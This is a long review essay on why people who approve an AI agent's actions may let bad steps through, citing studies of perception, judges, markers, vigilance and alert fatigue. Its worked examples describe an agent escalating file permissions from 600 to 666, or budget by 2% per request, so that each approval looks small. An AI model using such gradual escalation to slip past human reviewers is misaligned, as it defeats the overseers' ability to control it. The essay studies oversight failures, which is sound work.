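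People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also rated the rise in temperature higher, at 7.3 against 6.6, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The difference in perceived impact remained when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, and it also appeared with records from real lakes.

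A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests why. Both the lake data and the temperature data changed at a constant rate, but 73% of those who saw the lake data said it contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues then ran the same kinds of data through a statistical model that calculates the probability of a sudden shift at each point. The probabilities it calculated also tended to peak more sharply at particular years in the yes-or-no data on whether a lake froze. A slow rise in temperature can look like ordinary variation around an average, whereas a gradual fall in how often a lake freezes looks more like a switch from one state to another.

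The yes-or-no graph makes people take a real trend more seriously, but many of them do so because they see an abrupt change that never happened. All the graphs in the main experiment showed some warming, so the experiment could not measure how often people report warming when there is none. Without that false-alarm rate, it is unclear whether yes-or-no data make people better at distinguishing warming from no warming or only shift their threshold for reporting it. The effect on perceived impact is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

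A yes-or-no display would be accurate for file permissions, because access changes in jumps. Whether accounts outside the group can read a file changes from no to yes at 644 and then stays at yes, so a reviewer who saw only that answer would miss the move to 666. Also showing who can write to the file would reveal it.

### How far the comparison with agents' actions holds

Weight, hue, temperature and the size of a fish stock each vary along a single scale, but an agent's actions, such as reading a file, emailing a customer and deleting a backup, mostly differ in kind. Weber's law applies only to quantities, so it can't predict how many approvals it takes to get from a harmless action to a dangerous one. Difference thresholds also come from the limits of the senses, which aren't the problem when a reviewer reads text.

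The analogy is closer when an agent's requests differ mainly in amount, such as a spending limit or the number of records it copies or messages it sends. An agent that asked for 2% more budget each time would raise a $1,000 limit to about $2,700 in 50 requests, just as the swaps did with the bag. Even then, each request would contain an exact figure that a reviewer could compare with the first one, which isn't possible with the remembered colour of a couch.

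The timing also differs, because viewers watch a dissolving photograph without interruption, while a reviewer sees an agent's requests one at a time with other work in between. This is more like the condition in which Simons and colleagues put a blank screen between two pictures. People did slightly better in that condition than with gradual changes in one of two experiments. But the blank lasted a quarter of a second, and after several hours a reviewer who relies on memory is likely to remember earlier requests only coarsely.

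A written log fills that gap because it is precise and lasting, but Moore and colleagues' results suggest that having a record isn't enough. Temperature records covered the whole period, yet people on Twitter reacted as if normal weather were that of the past few years. They had no particular reason to look up temperatures from the 1980s before commenting on the cold. A reviewer with a few seconds for each decision has little more reason to look up the original setting, so the log will help mainly if the prompt shows that setting beside the proposed one.

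## Records of people who judge many cases in a row

Viewers in the slow-change experiments usually watched for less than a minute. Asylum judges, bank staff, baseball umpires and exam markers decide case after case for years, and records of their decisions can show whether one judgement affects the next.

A judgement can shift towards the previous case, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast. Suppose that an essay deserving 12 marks out of 20 follows one worth 16, and that the earlier essay shifts the mark by a tenth of the difference. The second essay gets 12.4 with assimilation and 11.6 with contrast. If the earlier essay were worth 8, these two results would swap. *Laws of concatenated perception* describes both effects in vision and calls them attractive and repulsive.

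Contrast is more dangerous than assimilation for someone whose agent asks for slightly more each time. In the earlier model, the tolerance was 5, each step went 0.8 further from the rule, and a reviewer who held to the rule rejected step 7. If assimilation made half of this reviewer's impression of each step come from their impression of the previous one, each step would look milder than it was, but never by more than 0.8, and the reviewer would reject step 8 instead. Contrast has no such limit, because a bad step looks mild after others that were nearly as bad. This is how the reviewer with the moving reference came to accept a departure of 40.

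### The pull of the last thing seen

Assimilation is well documented in vision. In 2014 Jason Fischer and David Whitney asked people to report the tilt of a striped patch, and their answers were biased towards the tilt of patches they had just seen. Frey and Whitney later proposed that this effect, called serial dependence, was why people misjudged the slowly changing couch. According to *The perceptual continuity field is retinotopic*, researchers have since found the effect in judgements of number, motion, position and the identity of faces.

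The effect lasts only seconds and a few trials, and *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* notes that it appeared when successive tilts were close together. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* points out that it is also typically much subtler than perceptual adaptation, a bias in the opposite direction that follows long exposure to one stimulus. Even for simple visual features, the recent past can therefore pull judgments toward it or push them away, depending partly on the length of exposure.

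Researchers also disagree about whether this pull, known as serial dependence, arises in perception, in short-term memory or in the decision. *Retention interval modulates motion-history biases in visual motion perception*, published in September 2026, still treats the question as open. If people are drawn towards what they last saw, the effect should hardly influence a reviewer who reads exact figures such as 644, several minutes apart. If they are drawn towards their own last answer, a reviewer who has just clicked "approve" might lean towards approving again.

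### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that people in three professions were less likely to decide a case favourably right after a favourable decision, and that the merits of the cases didn't explain the link.

Chen and colleagues' largest legal sample covers 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges in 45 American immigration courts between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and judges take them in order of arrival, so the strength of one case does not predict the strength of the next. Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases. The researchers estimated how much a judge's chance of granting asylum changed after a grant, allowing for the applicant's nationality, the judge's usual leniency and recent decisions by other judges in the same court.

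In an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, loan officers from Indian banks, with an average of ten years' experience, decided which old loan applications to approve. There were 188 officers, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*. Each session consisted of six applications in random order, and the experimenters knew how the loans had turned out. The officers approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones. If rejecting a bad loan counts as a hit, their d' was only about 0.5, so factors other than the file could have had a large influence on their decisions.

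When a batter lets a pitch go, Major League Baseball umpires judge whether it passed through a defined zone (a strike) or missed it (a ball). Cameras record where each pitch went, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place. In slides from 2015, they used about 1.5 million of these calls.

The table compares decisions made after one or two favourable decisions (grants, approvals or strikes) with those made after the same number of unfavourable ones. Each figure is how many percentage points less likely a favourable decision was in the first group.

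| Decision-makers | After one | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges, similar cases on the same day | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Loan officers paid for every approval | 8.1 | 7.5 (all pay schemes) |
| Umpires, consecutive pitches | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Umpires, pitches near the edge of the zone | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The first row leaves out judges who nearly always granted or nearly always refused asylum to applicants of a given kind. Across all the asylum decisions the effect was only half a percentage point.

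Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. A judge who has just seen two strong asylum claims expects the next to be weak and reads it with that expectation. Contrast could produce the same decisions, because an ordinary claim looks weaker after a strong one. To separate the two explanations, the researchers checked whether the previous case's quality affected the next decision after controlling for how the judge or loan officer had decided the previous case. They found no sign that it did, which favours the gambler's fallacy, but their measures of quality were too rough to rule out contrast.

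Each session of the loan experiment contained four good loans and two bad ones, so the next loan was good 60% of the time after a good loan and 80% of the time after a bad one. An officer who worked this out would have had a sound reason to reverse. But the experimenters had told the officers that the files were drawn at random from a large pool, and the reversals remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the true quality of the current loan. Officers who earned money only for correct decisions had more to gain from spotting the pattern, yet they reversed less.

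This evidence counts against a steady slide in standards. A person who behaved like these judges would be more likely to refuse 664 after approving 640 and 644. The similarity of the requests should make refusal even more likely, since the drop after a grant was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality (6.2 points against 2.0). We would expect the opposite if people tried to stay consistent with their last decision, which is the mechanism Gilbert saw in Milgram's experiments.

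But this tendency to reverse probably does little to slow drift. Judges who granted or refused nearly everything showed almost no reversal, and someone who approves 97% of an agent's steps is more like them than like the moderate judges. The effect was also much smaller for pitches that were easy to call and for more experienced judges.

Reversals don't add up over time either. If a judge grants 30% of cases after a refusal and 26.7% after a grant, the overall rate settles at about 29%. A judge can show this pattern for a whole career without their standard drifting.

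The study by Chen and colleagues also cannot rule out a gradual drift in judges' standards alongside the reversals from one case to the next. They adjusted for each judge's last five decisions because a judge's leniency may change gradually. That was the right choice for measuring reversals, but it removes much of the drift that a judge might show over months or years.

### Markers who change over weeks and years

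Research on exam marking looks directly for the slower movement. The difficulty is that a marker who gives low marks may be harsh or may have received weak scripts. Many-facet Rasch models separate these possibilities by treating each influence on a mark as its own quantity. Eckes, who studied a German-language examination, used four: examinees, raters, criteria and tasks. In a simple form with one task, the model is

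log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold for mark k

where Pₖ is the chance that a script receives mark k. Suppose that a rater of average severity, which the model sets at 0, is equally likely to give a script 3 or 4. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the odds of a 4 over a 3 fall to about 0.61, so when the mark is one of those two it will be a 4 only 38% of the time.

The model works only if raters mark some of the same scripts. If two people mark the same 50 scripts and one gives lower marks, that person is harsher, and analysts can adjust for this in the scripts that person marked alone. To look for drift, they estimate each rater's severity separately for each period.

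Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked raters' severity over five successive periods of essay marking in a Californian examination. The raters drifted towards the mean, so harsh ones became more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Some of that drift may come from the feedback that the raters' team leaders received and passed on during the marking. Some could also be statistical, since a rater may look unusually harsh in the first period partly by chance and would then look more ordinary in the second.

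In other studies, individual raters changed over time but not in a common direction. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English writing paper from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable, so it was hard to predict how someone would mark the next time the exam was given. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that individuals' accuracy in marking an English essay varied significantly over time, but that novices, experienced raters and team leaders changed in similar ways. Experience apparently did little to protect these markers, although it protected the judges in Chen's data to some extent.

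*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, by the testing company Measurement Incorporated, reports how much the company's own scoring shifted over time. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, and the marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one scaled score point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. The company has an interest in finding its own scores reliable, but a small total effect is believable because the shifts went in different directions.

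A small net error is less reassuring when reviewers approve an agent's actions than when raters score students. A student's score adds up many marks, so a lenient mark on one trait can offset a harsh one on another. But wrongly refusing a harmless request doesn't undo the damage from approving a dangerous one.

These models can also miss a change in severity that all raters share. Severity has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the average rater at zero in each analysis. If every rater became more lenient by the same amount, the higher marks could look like the result of better scripts. To detect a shared change, analysts need a fixed reference, such as old scripts that the raters mark again. A lone reviewer has no colleagues to be compared with, and therefore no group average to drift towards.

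### When bad cases become rare

In the marking studies, researchers can't choose what the raters see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) controlled the series and varied how often one kind of item appeared. Over seven studies, they found that people widened a category when clear examples of it became rare.

In Study 1, participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and said whether each one was blue. For half the participants, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the rest, that share dropped after 200 dots to 40%, then to 28%, 16%, and 6% for the last 650. By the end, this group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The shift affected colours in the middle of the range, while the group judged very purple and very blue dots much as before.

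| Study | People | What they judged | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Whether a dot was blue | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | More dots counted as blue |
| 2 | 39 | The same | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | The same |
| 3 | 91 | The same | The same, with requests to be consistent and, for some, a prize | The same |
| 4 | 37 | The same | The fall was gradual for some and sudden for others | The same |
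| 5 | 22 | The same | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer dots counted as blue |
| 6 | 48 | Whether a face was a threat | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More faces counted as threats |
| 7 | 84 | Whether a research proposal should go ahead | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More proposals rejected |

Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. In Study 3, asking participants to be consistent didn't help either, but offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent reduced the estimated shift by about 30%. Paying the loan officers more for accuracy had also reduced their reversals.

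In Levari and colleagues' Study 7, which most resembles approving an agent's actions, students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on volunteers. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical with the help of about 350 online raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching. At first, a third of the proposals were of each kind. As the unethical proposals disappeared, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

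The groups for whom nothing changed judged up to 1,000 dots, 800 faces or 240 proposals, and answered almost exactly the same way at the end as at the start. Repetition alone didn't loosen their standards, at least within one session.

Levari and colleagues attribute the effect to people comparing each item with recent ones. An ambiguous proposal looks worse among harmless proposals than among cruel ones, and this contrast builds up over many items. Whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once made no measurable difference. Those two groups differed by 0.7 on a scale where each differed from the unchanged group by more than 15. Testing the claim about drift would require a different gradual-versus-abrupt comparison, though, because the study varied how quickly blue dots became rare and didn't lead anyone step by step from a purple dot to a blue one.

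Study 5 is the only one of Levari and colleagues' seven studies in which people narrowed a category. As blue dots became more common, participants stopped counting some borderline dots as blue. If the same happened with dangerous requests, a reviewer who saw more and more of them would let borderline ones through. But the experiment had 22 participants and concerned colour, and the researchers didn't run the ethics-board task with unethical proposals becoming more common.

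One team repeated the basic colour result several times, but always with students at a single university, so independent replication would help. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in a list of studies that researchers would like repeated, nominates the paper and calls for collaborators.

Other research has found the opposite effect of rarity. As Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain, people searching images for a target usually miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested both effects on images of blood cells and found that feedback after each answer can determine which way people shift when they don't know in advance how rare the targets are. Levari's participants could not have received such feedback, since there is no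 correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue.

### A reviewer who sees almost only sound steps

Most of what a well-behaved agent proposes is harmless, so if Levari's result carries over, reviewing its work should make a person stricter about borderline steps. For example, suppose each step has a badness from 0 to 10, and the reviewer rejects anything more than 1 point worse than the recent average. If half of the steps are at 2 and half at 8, the average is 5 and the limit is 6. If the share at 8 then falls to 6%, the average drops to about 2.4 and the limit to about 3.4, so the reviewer now rejects a step at 5 that would have passed before.

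The same rule loosens the limit if the agent's ordinary steps get worse. Suppose they rise gradually from 2 to 5 while 6% of steps remain at 8. The average rises to about 5.2 and the limit to 6.2, so the reviewer is more permissive than at the start. Comparing steps with recent ones therefore makes the reviewer stricter as the agent behaves better and laxer as it behaves worse.

A few requests to widen permissions among hundreds of harmless requests would barely move the average, so a reviewer should notice a request for 666 permissions more easily in a mixed workload than in an unbroken run of permission changes. This depends on people comparing all kinds of steps with one another. In the asylum courts, the previous case affected the decision most when it resembled the current one. If a reviewer compares permission requests only with other permission requests, earlier harmless file edits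 would do little to make the 666 request easier to notice.

Reviewers also get uneven feedback on their decisions, so it is hard to say whether they would behave like Levari's participants or like the people who miss rare targets. A reviewer who refuses a harmless request soon finds out, because the agent can't finish the job, but one who approves letting every user change a payment system's settings may hear nothing for months. If reviewers learn mainly from such feedback, they will learn that refusals cause problems and approvals are safe, which could push them towards leniency even though most of the steps they see are sound.

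The records show fairly clearly that people's standards shift, but the direction varies with the task. The judges, loan officers and umpires tended to follow one decision with the opposite one, exam markers drifted in different directions or moved towards their colleagues' standards, and the ethics boards became stricter. The clearest case of people becoming more permissive as the items got worse comes from 22 students judging the colour of dots, which is far too little evidence to establish that reviewers generally loosen their standards.

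## Experiments on long watches and repeated warnings

A person can also let bad steps through because the work is long and dull. During the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by radar on long flights, and they missed more the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948.

Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes the test Mackworth devised. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of about 1,200 movements, and they had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

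Detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the same problem in tank crews. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. People who took a break recovered completely. In another version of the experiment, participants waited for a telephone message. When it came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their performance rose sharply. Telling people in advance to expect more signals during a certain part of the watch made no difference.

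Mackworth's clock test may exaggerate the decline for someone who reads text. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal didn't move, detection fell only slightly, and nearly all of the drop came in the first 35 minutes or so. Detection fell more when the signal moved, as Mackworth's pointer did, and Teichner attributed this partly to tired eyes.

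### Less able or less willing to report

In 1963, two teams used signal detection theory to test whether people on watch had lost sensitivity or changed their threshold for reporting a signal. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people had become more reluctant to report, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the debate from then to the present.

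By the late 1970s most of the evidence suggested that people on long watches missed signals because they became more reluctant to report them, rather than less able to detect them. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came about every 2.5 seconds or faster and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. It did not fall when the display showed everything they needed to make the judgement. Checking file permissions is the easier kind of task if the prompt shows 600 beside 666, because the reviewer doesn't have to remember 600.

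See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority of them. The average fall was 0.71, but they divided each fall by the variation left over within the experiment, so the figure isn't comparable with the 0.86 claimed for the penny jars. The size of the fall depended on the pace, on whether people had to remember the standard, and on whether they judged something physical, such as brightness, or symbols, such as digits. An agent's reviewer reads symbols at a slow pace, and only four of the conditions were like that, which is far too few to rely on. Sensitivity didn't fall in the one where the standard was on display, and fell by an average of 0.78 in the three where people had to remember it.

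Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the loss measured in modern experiments is not real, because the tasks are so easy that people hardly ever raise a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 4 flags 84% of bad steps and about one good step in 740. After an hour, the reviewer's d' is still 4, but they are more reluctant to flag steps, so they flag 50% of the bad ones and almost none of the good ones. If each half of the session contains 100 good steps and 100 bad ones, there will probably be no false alarms in either half. The usual correction for zeros then puts the false-alarm rate at about 0.5% in both halves, and d' appears to fall from 3.6 to 2.6, although only the reviewer's cut-off for flagging has changed.

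To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For some participants, a few of the other words named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall during the task when the researchers included all the words in the analysis. When they compared only the targets with the other animals, people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

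In newer experiments, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people detect it at each strength. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and reluctance to report a signal shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't looking misses even an obvious signal. The first vigilance study to use this method found all three changes. When other researchers applied it to a large set of laboratory and online data that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, they found lapses instead.

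The evidence is therefore strongest for reluctance, and it is also good for lapses. Sensitivity may fall as well, most plausibly in fast tasks that depend on memory, but the average of 0.71 can't be relied on because researchers obtained it before they had good ways to separate changes in sensitivity from reluctance and lapses.

People may become reluctant to report signals partly because they learn how rare the signals are. Teichner complained that experimenters usually gave people a short practice with far more signals than the watch would contain. People who expect the watch to be like the practice will report too many signals at first and then adjust. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation. People at first reported more signals than there were, and the number of reports then fell towards the true number. Some of the decrement may therefore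 be a sensible correction, although people who correct in this way still miss more signals.

This is technically drift, because the cut-off moves without anyone deciding to move it. But the people watching Mackworth's pointer became less ready to report a skipped step, and didn't come to think that skipped steps were acceptable. A reviewer whose reference point has moved may be certain that a file has gone from 664 to 666 and see nothing wrong with it. The formula for c gives the same result for both people, because c is calculated only from what they flag.

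### Exhaustion and boredom

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than a person can restore it. The opposing view is that it demands too little, so people get bored and think about something else. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues review the evidence for both views in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025).

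Performance falls more steeply on harder tasks, and lack of sleep makes the fall worse, as one would expect if attention runs out. But people have also done worse on an undemanding task alone than when they had a second task, and they report more wandering thoughts as a watch goes on. Making the task more varied or engaging can improve performance. One experiment found a decline when the mental load was low or high but none when it was moderate, though other researchers haven't always replicated that result.

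A simple theory of exhaustion doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone message. If people had run out of attention after an hour, a few encouraging words shouldn't have restored it. People could have drawn briefly on a reserve, though, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards help only for a short time. A compromise theory holds that people's capacity for attention stays the same but their control over it weakens, so more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. That would explain why both rest and a jolt can help, but researchers have not tested the theory extensively.

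How much people care about the result may also matter. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall with time, and suggest that the high stakes are the reason. Peter Hancock argues that the decrement comes from making people keep a watch they didn't choose. Letting people set their own pace seems to help, but someone who supervises an agent often can't do that, because the agent's requests arrive on its schedule.

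Feedback helps too. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback and by 0.40 with it. People given feedback also became less reluctant to report than the others did. An agent's reviewer seldom gets such feedback.

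### Missing what is rare

Rare bad steps can be easy to miss from the first minute of a review. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If 100 of 10,000 steps were bad, a reviewer would let 7 of them through at the lower miss rate and 30 at the higher one.

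Training doesn't remove this low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those affected. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that far fewer than one in a hundred cases in cancer screening and airport checks contains a target. The mammogram readers who didn't get worse over a session may therefore still have missed more cancers than they would have if cancer were common.

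A shifted criterion explains much of the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. The bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there, so they probably made people readier to say yes rather than better at telling targets from other items.

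Other causes contribute. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row may press that button before they have finished looking, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls a motor response bias. Haste can't be the whole explanation, since forcing people to slow down didn't solve the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. They tested 60 people, comparing targets that appeared in 10% of trials with targets that appeared in 50%, so their rare targets were ten times as common as Wolfe's.

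Rest shouldn't remove the part of the effect that comes from expecting few targets, because a rested reviewer still knows that nearly every step is sound. Levari's ethics boards became stricter when bad cases grew rare, but they were deciding what counted as unethical, whereas luggage screeners already know that guns are forbidden and have to decide whether a dark shape is one.

### The same warning again

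Approval prompts also resemble security warnings, which interrupt people while they are trying to do something else. Psychologists define habituation as a decreased response to repeated stimulation, and it can start after very few repeats. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings. Some of that drop is harmless, because people need less time to reread a message than to read it the first time.

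Brain scans suggest that the change goes beyond faster reading. The same review reports that activity in the brain's visual areas drops noticeably when a person sees a warning for the second time. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, call this drop repetition suppression. The brain is doing less with the picture, but the person may still have taken in the message, since a familiar picture may take less work to recognise.

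*When information security depends on font size* summarises research by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, which found that habituation can also spread to new warnings that look like notifications a person has already seen. If an agent uses the same box and button to ask to read a file and to ask to give everyone access to a settings file, a person who has approved hundreds of the first kind of request could become inattentive to the second.

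Hospitals and clinics have the largest records of people dismissing alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York over three and a half years. Their software produced 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

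Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show that one person's acceptance falls by 10% with every repeat. Low acceptance could also cause repeats, since a clinician who ignores a vaccination reminder is likely to see it again.

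Ancker and colleagues also tested whether 46 clinicians accepted fewer of six new reminders over time, and found no decline. But in an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Too many alerts can't be the full explanation either, because clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of the new reminders.

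People may stop responding to alerts because they have learned that most are useless. Someone who dismisses an alarm that is nearly always false is making a reasonable guess, and will still make it when rested. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes staff who switched alarms off because there were too many. Alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. Repeating the same prompts will hardly help a reviewer who has concluded that they are pointless.

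### Trust in a system that rarely fails

A reliable machine gives people another reason to look less closely. When automation takes over a task, the operator becomes a supervisor who waits for it to go wrong. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that the old problems of watchkeeping return when it malfunctions. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for insufficient checking of a system that usually works.

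In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. A developer who writes one part of a program while monitoring an agent's work on another has the same competing demands on their attention.

Checking less is sometimes the right choice. If an agent makes one harmful request in a thousand and each check takes a minute, a reviewer who checks every request spends almost 17 hours for each harmful one they could catch. Complacency becomes dangerous when reviewers carry the trust they developed on easy tasks over to harder or riskier ones.

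### Telling a tired reviewer from one whose standard has moved

Comparing a slow series with a sudden jump distinguishes a reviewer whose reference point has moved from one who has stopped looking, because the second misses both. The comparison is less clear for a reviewer who is tired but still looking. On a long watch, detection of strong signals declines less than detection of weak ones, and a sudden jump is often easier to see. Tiredness could therefore produce a small difference in detection between gradual and abrupt changes, even if the reviewer's idea of acceptable permissions has not changed.

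If a reviewer starts catching bad steps again after a half-hour break, tiredness is the likely cause of the misses, as it was for Mackworth's volunteers. If nothing improves, the cause may be drift, but it may also be that bad steps are rare, the prompts are useless or the reviewer trusts the agent too much, since rest changes none of these. Pointing at the final setting and asking whether it is acceptable would be more informative. A reviewer who was only tired, inattentive or too trusting should be alarmed to see 666 permissions on a payment service's settings file, while one whose standard has moved will say they look fine.

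The best-known evidence that breaks restore judgement comes from Israeli parole hearings, but it is less reliable than its fame suggests. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011) that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero between food breaks, then returned to about 65% after each break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The near-zero figure rests on few cases, because only some sessions ran that long. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that on most days the rate didn't fall quite so far.

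Attributing the judges' decisions to fatigue or hunger makes sense only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) examined 227 further decisions and interviewed lawyers and a judge involved in the hearings. They found that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole regardless of when the judge had last eaten. In their *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011), Danziger and colleagues maintained that the effect persisted.

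Judges' planning could also create part of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, and a judge who has ten minutes left before lunch may put off a case that looks long. The last cases in a session would then be disproportionately quick refusals, even if the judge's standard never changed. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated this and concluded that the original analysis had overestimated the effect. Tiredness may still have contributed, but the fall from 65% to zero doesn't show how much.

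An agent's requests don't arrive in random order either. An agent usually reads files before it changes them, and it may ask for wider access only after a narrower permission has failed. A reviewer's approval rate may therefore fall towards the end of a session because the requests have become riskier. If the rate holds steady while the requests get riskier, the reviewer may have become more lenient.

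## What people do when they approve AI agents' actions

Suppose one person decides on 200 of an agent's actions in a session, and the agent asks to set the permissions on the payment service's settings file to 666. The request could come early or late in the session, and the permissions could still be 600 or could already have been loosened in steps to 640, 644 and 664. Each explanation for lax approval predicts a different pattern of approvals across these cases.

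| Explanation | Climb compared with jump | Late compared with early |
|---|---|---|
| The reference point moves | More approvals after a climb | No difference |
| The reviewer gets tired | Little difference | More approvals late, on both routes |
| Bad requests are rare | Little difference | Many approvals at both points |
| The reviewer has good reason to trust the agent | Little difference | Fewer checks late, but no more harm |

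The last row needs a different test. A reviewer who trusts an agent because it has never done anything dangerous will probably miss a dangerous request planted by an experimenter, but that miss is little evidence of whether the trust was reasonable. Better evidence would be a record in which people checked less and damage from the agent's own actions did not increase.

The first row depends on what else happens in the session. In the moving-reference model, the reviewer never rejected a series that grew by 0.8 at a time. But if nine harmless actions, all at zero, separate consecutive permission requests, the reference point falls almost to zero each time, and the reviewer rejects the seventh request. In a mixed session, gradual escalation therefore gets approved only if the reviewer compares permission requests mainly with one another.

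Sessions of 200 approvals may also be unusual outside programming. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Ten steps leave little time for fatigue, but standards can still drift in that time, as when the settings file's permissions went from 600 to 666 in only four approvals.

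Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through. Most often it was a wrong decision or an invented fact, which later steps then reused. An AI model annotated the runs without a human check, and nobody was approving the agents' actions. If the pattern is typical, though, reviewers more often face an early mistake that looks ordinary than a long series of growing requests.

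### What a 93% approval rate can mean

The most quoted approval rate comes from Anthropic, which reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 the company put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex. Both figures appeared in posts promoting auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides on actions in the user's place, so the company had an interest in making manual approval look weak.

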